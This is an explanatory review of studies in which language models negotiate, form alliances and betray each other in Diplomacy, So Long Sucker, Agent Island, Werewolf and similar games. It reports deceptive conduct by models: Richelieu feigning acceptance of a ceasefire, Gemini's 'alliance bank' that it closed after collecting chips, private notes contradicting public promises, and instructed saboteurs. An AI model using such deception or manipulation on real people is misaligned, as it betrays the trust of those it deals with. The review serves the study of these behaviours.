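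If France promises Italy peace and then writes in its diary that it will attack Rome, the diary entry is evidence that France planned the attack before it gave its orders. But France may have made that plan after sending the promise. The evidence that France lied would be much stronger if it wrote the entry between two rounds of messages and then repeated the promise.

Kimi-K2 offered Italy peace in autumn 1906 and invaded in spring 1908. In its diary entry for the invasion, it wrote that moving an army from Tuscany to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion". This is good evidence that it planned the attack. But the published entry doesn't mention the earlier offer, so it can't show whether Kimi-K2 meant to keep its word in 1906.

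Richelieu's notes come at a more useful point, because it considers whether to deceive a player before writing to them. In one game it played Germany, and England offered a ceasefire and a joint attack on France. Richelieu suspected a trick. It pretended to accept, told France that it wanted to stop fighting, and left its unit in Belgium, where it blocked England's attack. It apparently planned the deception before sending the message. The idea of deceiving people came partly from Richelieu's designers, though, since their instructions say that it can actively deceive others and their routine raises the question each time. The harness's diary prompt similarly asks models whether they intend to keep their agreements.

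Guan and colleagues also used the players' notes to check their guesses about one another's goals. Richelieu played every seat, using GPT-4 in some and Llama 3 in others, and each player guessed the goals the others had written down. With both models, the guesses were right about 75% of the time. One copy of Richelieu can therefore often predict the goals in another's notes, but the test doesn't show that the notes determine what Richelieu does.

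A note may also leave out the real reason for a move. The model can reason before it writes the note, and it reasons again before it writes its orders. The harness's template for writing orders has fields for the board, the turn's messages and the diary, so the orders could be based on any of these.

Researchers could test whether a model's diary drives its orders by changing one note and keeping everything else the same. If France's diary says "attack Rome", they could replace this with "keep the peace" and ask for orders many times. If France still attacks just as often, the note wasn't driving the attack. *Democratizing Diplomacy* varied the list of possible moves, the advice on support orders and the record of past orders in its prompt tests, but left the diary in place. Richelieu's tests did add memory separately, and its win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.2%, so stored notes can affect play,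 though they don't always improve it. When *Democratizing Diplomacy* removed the record of past orders, more of Devstral-Small's orders succeeded, apparently because it had been copying its earlier ones.

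## Coalition games beyond Diplomacy

A Diplomacy score reflects good moves as well as good alliances. In some other games, nobody can win without other players' support. Some of these games also make it easier to tell whether an agent succeeded by calculating or by talking.

### Six parties and one project

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss a project, such as an airport, and must settle five issues. Each issue has three to five options, so there are 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, worth at most 100 in total, and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties accept it, including the project's developer and its funder.

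A hypothetical deal for an airport might specify an out-of-town site, a medium subsidy, some jobs for local people, strong environmental protection and no compensation for a rival airport.

| Party | Site | Subsidy | Jobs | Environment | Compensation | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 20 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 62 | 55 |
| Funder | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 68 | 60 |
| Union | 5 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
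| Town | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 55 | 45 |
| Environmental group | 25 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 55 | 50 |
| Rival airport | 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Everyone except the rival accepts, so the deal passes. Suppose compensation would raise the rival's score by 35 points and lower the developer's by 10. The rival would then accept, but the developer would fall to 52, below its minimum. Weaker environmental protection could give the developer 8 points back, but if it lowered the environmental group's score by 20, that group would refuse instead. The developer can choose to leave out either the rival or the environmental group, but it can't satisfy both this way.

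In the experiment, the developer opens with its favourite deal. The agents then speak four times each, and the developer makes a final proposal. A program compares this proposal with the parties' minimum scores instead of putting it to a vote, so no agent can talk another into accepting less. Talking helps only by revealing what the parties want or by changing what the developer proposes.

In the main version, 55 of the 720 deals pass and 12 satisfy everybody. A program given all the scores could list these deals at once, but the agents have to infer one another's preferences. GPT-4 guessed the other parties' favourite options correctly 61% of the time from the project description alone, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5.

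### When more calculation made agreement harder

The researchers had GPT-4 reason privately before each message, using up to five steps. It calculated its own score for earlier deals, guessed the other players' preferences, listed candidate deals, chose one and planned its next turn. The researchers then removed some of the steps.

| Private reasoning | Final deals that passed |
|---|---|
| All five steps | 15% |
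| No list of candidates | 45% |
| No list of candidates and no plan | 28% |
| No list of candidates and no scoring of earlier deals | 81% |
| No list, no scoring and no guesses about the others | 60% |

With all five steps, GPT-4 never proposed a deal below its own minimum, yet it had the lowest success rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that listing candidate deals led it to pick ones that scored well for itself, and that it adapted more to the other agents without this step. The weaker GPT-3.5 did better with the extra calculation, probably because it made more arithmetic mistakes than GPT-4.

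Guessing the other players' preferences raised GPT-4's success rate from 60% to 81%, and planning raised it from 28% to 45%. Each version played only about 20 games, so chance could explain either gain, but the gap between 15% and 81% is much too large to be chance. An agent can therefore calculate its own interests accurately and still plan a poor coalition, because it also needs to know what the others will accept.

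### Greedy agents and saboteurs

The researchers next told some agents to be greedy, or to sabotage the talks by isolating one party.

| Instructions | Final deals that passed |
|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% |
| One party that wants limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| The developer is greedy | 27% |
| A saboteur chooses its own target | 63% |
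| A saboteur has an assigned target | 58% |

Only the drop with a greedy developer is clearly larger than chance. The developer writes the final deal, so it can ruin the agreement without influencing anybody. In the ordinary game, the developer could leave out any one of the four parties that had no veto, but in the saboteur games a deal had to satisfy all five other parties. This stricter rule may explain part of the drop with a saboteur.

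The final deals provide better evidence of influence. Assigned targets scored lower in them. The attack worked best when the saboteur had the same preferences as the developer and funder, which gave it two powerful allies. Saboteurs that chose their own targets often proposed deals that most parties disliked, and the other agents tended to side with the majority.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the study with other models and confirmed that greedy and hostile agents harm the group. But they found faults in the original code. If the developer failed to make a valid final proposal, the code counted its last valid one instead, which inflated the success rates. The evaluation also lowered the developer's minimum by 10 points, which could make more deals pass.

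The reproduction also casts doubt on Abdelnabi and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 revealed secret scores in 25% of its public answers. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the code published an agent's private reasoning whenever the agent left out a formatting tag, and that this caused most of the leaks in their own runs. They conclude that the five games, all about construction projects, can't rank models objectively because the models' relative performance varied from game to game.

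### Seven players and a jury

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven language models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private chat, makes a speech to the group and votes in secret to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a finalist needs the support of players it may have helped to eliminate.

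The game has no board and nothing to divide, so almost everything depends on talk and votes. It still requires some planning, because a player has to work out which blocs exist and who would be easy to beat in the final.

In 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was clearly the best. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equal. Murphy gives each model a skill rating, and a model's chance of winning is its rating divided by the sum of all seven players' ratings. GPT-5.5 is rated 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. Against six opponents rated 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of games.

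The published excerpts from one game show how the alliances worked. (Letters replace the players' random code names here.) In the first round, A and B agreed not to vote against each other. With five players left, A, B and C all voted to remove D. D voted against A, while D's ally E voted against B, so they split their votes. When only A, B and C remained, any two could remove the third, as in the three-player majority game. A and C removed B. A told the jury that voting against its ally proved it had followed its principles, but C won.

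Jurors were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer (95% confidence interval: 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI models and too small to detect for Anthropic's. Since the finalists were anonymous, the jurors may have been responding to a familiar style or similar standards of judgement.

This could have helped GPT-5.5 against other companies' models, but it can't easily explain its lead over GPT-5.2, which would have benefited from the same votes. The results also don't show whether GPT-5.5 won by persuading others or by making better choices about whom to remove. Murphy doesn't report how often each model broke a pact, though researchers could count this from the private messages and votes in the logs.

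lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* has a similar design, with public and private conversations, alliances and votes.

### So Long Sucker

The mathematician John Nash and three other game theorists devised So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players each start with chips of their own colour and take turns adding a chip to a pile. When two chips of the same colour are played in a row on a pile, the player of that colour captures the pile, discards one chip and keeps the rest. A player with no chips left can ask the others for one, but is eliminated if they all refuse. The last remaining player wins, so players need allies but must eventually abandon them.

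Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, removed negotiation from the game, so a player without chips was eliminated. They trained three kinds of agent by trial and error. The agents averaged 102 to 108 points, about half the maximum of roughly 200, while random play averaged −9.

These points are a poor measure of alliance-building, however. An agent gained up to 5 points for each legal move, with smaller rewards later in the game, and lost 5 for an illegal one. Under the published formula, an agent that made only legal moves for 61 steps, about the average length of a game, would earn about 190 points whatever its strategy. The agents were mainly learning the rules, and they still made some illegal moves after thousands of games.

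*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* describes a study from January 2026 of 162 games in which language models could talk to each other. In short games with three chips each, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. With seven chips each, Gemini won 90%, GPT-OSS won 10%, and the other two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, won none.

The write-up credits Gemini's success in long games to manipulation. Gemini offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed. But long games also require players to keep track of more chips and captures, so Gemini may have won because it followed the board better than its opponents. The win rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

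The count of 237 "gaslighting phrases" is also weak evidence. It covers four expressions, including "Look at the board" and "You're hallucinating". Language models do lose track of games, so some of these remarks may have been accurate corrections. In one example, Gemini complained that another player kept announcing captures that hadn't happened.

In 107 cases, a model's private note contradicted its public message. Gemini, for example, publicly invited Yellow to work together while writing privately that it should join Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. Such a contradiction is better evidence of a planned lie than a diary entry written after the conversation. GPT-OSS never used the notes, so this method can't show whether it was lying.

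In another 16 games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never mentioned the bank and talked about taking turns instead. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* concludes that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. That is possible, but four copies of one model may also agree easily because they tend to make and accept the same proposals. Their win rates of about 25% each don't show fair play, since four identical players would average 25% however ruthless they were.

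### Choosing among statements in Werewolf

In Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves and the other five are villagers. The werewolves kill somebody each night, and everyone debates and votes on whom to remove each day. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an agent that works in three steps. A language model first guesses each player's role and rates how far to trust that player. It then drafts several different statements or moves. Finally, a small network trained by playing many games picks one.

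The researchers removed the parts one after another and had the weakened agents play against the full ones.

| Agent | Wins as villagers | Wins as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Language model picks from the drafts | 23% | 61% |
| Language model writes only one draft | 22% | 61% |
| No separate guesses about roles either | 16% | 54% |

The trained network added 7 points for villagers and 9 for werewolves, and guessing roles added 6 and 7. Generating several drafts added almost nothing unless the trained network chose among them. If the published margins are standard errors, chance could explain any one of these gains, but not the total of 14 to 16 points.

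A language model can apparently write a good statement without being good at choosing what to say. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in rock-paper-scissors. It correctly reasoned in all 100 games that it should choose at random, but still favoured rock.

The trained network chose silent moves as well as statements. The Doctor, a villager who can save one player each night, does best to save himself on the first night. The full agent did this 94% of the time, compared with 62% for an agent without the network. Some of the gain therefore came from better moves rather than better talk. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to test one version that uses the network only for statements and another that uses it only for silent moves.

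Xu and colleagues also built an agent modelled on Cicero. A trained network chose from 13 preset actions, such as claiming to be a particular role, and a language model put the choice into words. This agent did worse than their full agent, which suggests that a planner can gain from choosing among whole statements. Cicero's value filter also chose among whole statements, but only for a minority of Cicero's messages.

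The team also recruited 160 people. With six people in the other seats, the full agent won 52% of its games, the same rate as a human player, and a plain language-model agent won 42%. The margins of error are wide enough that the 10-point gap could be due to chance. People knew which player was the AI, so the agent's results didn't depend on passing as human.

### Training agents to listen and to speak

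*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Among Us in which crewmates do tasks around a map while a hidden impostor tries to kill them. After someone finds a body, the players talk and vote.

Crewmates learned to listen by predicting the impostor after each message, and to speak by earning a reward when a message moved the other crewmates' suspicions towards the real impostor. Together, these methods doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but this result doesn't show how much each skill contributed.

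This reward measures persuasion directly, as a change in what the listeners believe. The test is also an easy one, because the crewmates share a goal and gain nothing by betraying each other. A speaker needs to supply evidence but doesn't have to win over anyone with different interests.

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) separated moves from speech more fully in Avalon, another game of hidden roles. Its agent chose moves by searching ahead and prepared speeches by answering a list of questions about whom to suspect and what to say. The researchers improved the two parts separately before joining them. In 30 games, each with one person and five agents, they found the agents' win rate comparable to people's, though 30 games are too few to detect a modest difference.

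### What each test can show

| Test | Could calculation alone win? | Could talk alone win? | Does anything check statements against actions? | Did people play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project negotiation (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | Yes, if the agent knew the scores | No, the minimum scores are fixed | No, the game ends with the deal | No |
| *Agent Island* (Murphy) | Unlikely, since others vote | Largely | The logs would allow it | No |
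| So Long Sucker without talk (Sharan and Adak) | Yes | No | There are no statements | No |
| So Long Sucker with talk (*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*) | Perhaps | No, players must also capture piles | Partly, through private notes | No |
| Werewolf (Xu and colleagues) | Unlikely, since others vote | Perhaps, for a werewolf | Partly, as agents rate each speaker's reliability | Yes, 160 |
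| Among Us (Sarkar and colleagues) | Yes, by finishing the tasks | Perhaps, by exposing the impostor | Players can compare claims with what they saw | No |
| Avalon (Light and colleagues) | Unlikely, since others vote | Unlikely, as moves matter too | Players can compare claims with votes | Yes, 10 |

None of these tests reproduces the alliance between Austria and Italy, in which both sides can gain for years by keeping their word. The project negotiation ends as soon as there is a deal, so nobody has a promise to keep. *Agent Island* and So Long Sucker have only one winner, so alliances must eventually break. Players cast as werewolves have to lie. A broken promise in these games may show that a model understands the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would betray a partner worth keeping.

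Testing with copies of one model is a problem in other games besides So Long Sucker. The 81% success rate in the project negotiation came from six GPT-4 agents, all instructed to compromise. When GPT-3.5 played the developer, success fell to 50%. The drop could reflect GPT-3.5's weaker arithmetic as well as the loss of a shared way of thinking, so a better test would mix different models of similar strength.

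Win rates can also hide poor decisions. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses nine-player Werewolf to argue that researchers should examine the whole game. A villager may vote sensibly on the evidence and still lose because a werewolf lied well.

Comparing the same game with and without language would help show what talking contributes. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison for two-party bargaining and found that removing the other side's natural language didn't change the ranking of three models, though the models were already far apart. Removing language might matter more in a coalition game, because players also use talk to choose their partners.

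*Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates talks between Belgian political parties and grades the result against the coalition agreement the real parties adopted. This is a more realistic standard than a win rate, although a language model may have seen the real agreement during training.

### What models did well and badly

In 2023, GPT-4 could usually find an acceptable deal when 55 were possible, but its success rate fell from 81% to 30% when Abdelnabi and colleagues raised the parties' minimum scores so that only 17 deals were acceptable. The 2026 reproduction used GPT-4o and smaller models, so it doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

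The *Agent Island* results from May 2026 suggest rapid progress at winning votes. Murphy estimates that GPT-5.3-codex would beat a version of DeepSeek-R1 92% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 78% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most persuasive models in the 2025 Diplomacy experiment with an isolated Turkey, but it ranked 42nd of 49 in *Agent Island*. Changing one weak model's opinion of an enemy is probably much easier than surviving five votes among capable rivals.

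Models can now propose pacts, remember them over several rounds and give reasons for their votes. They seem less reliable at acting together as allies, as when D and E split their votes. That example comes from only one game, but the released logs would let researchers measure how often allies vote together and whether the best models do so more often.
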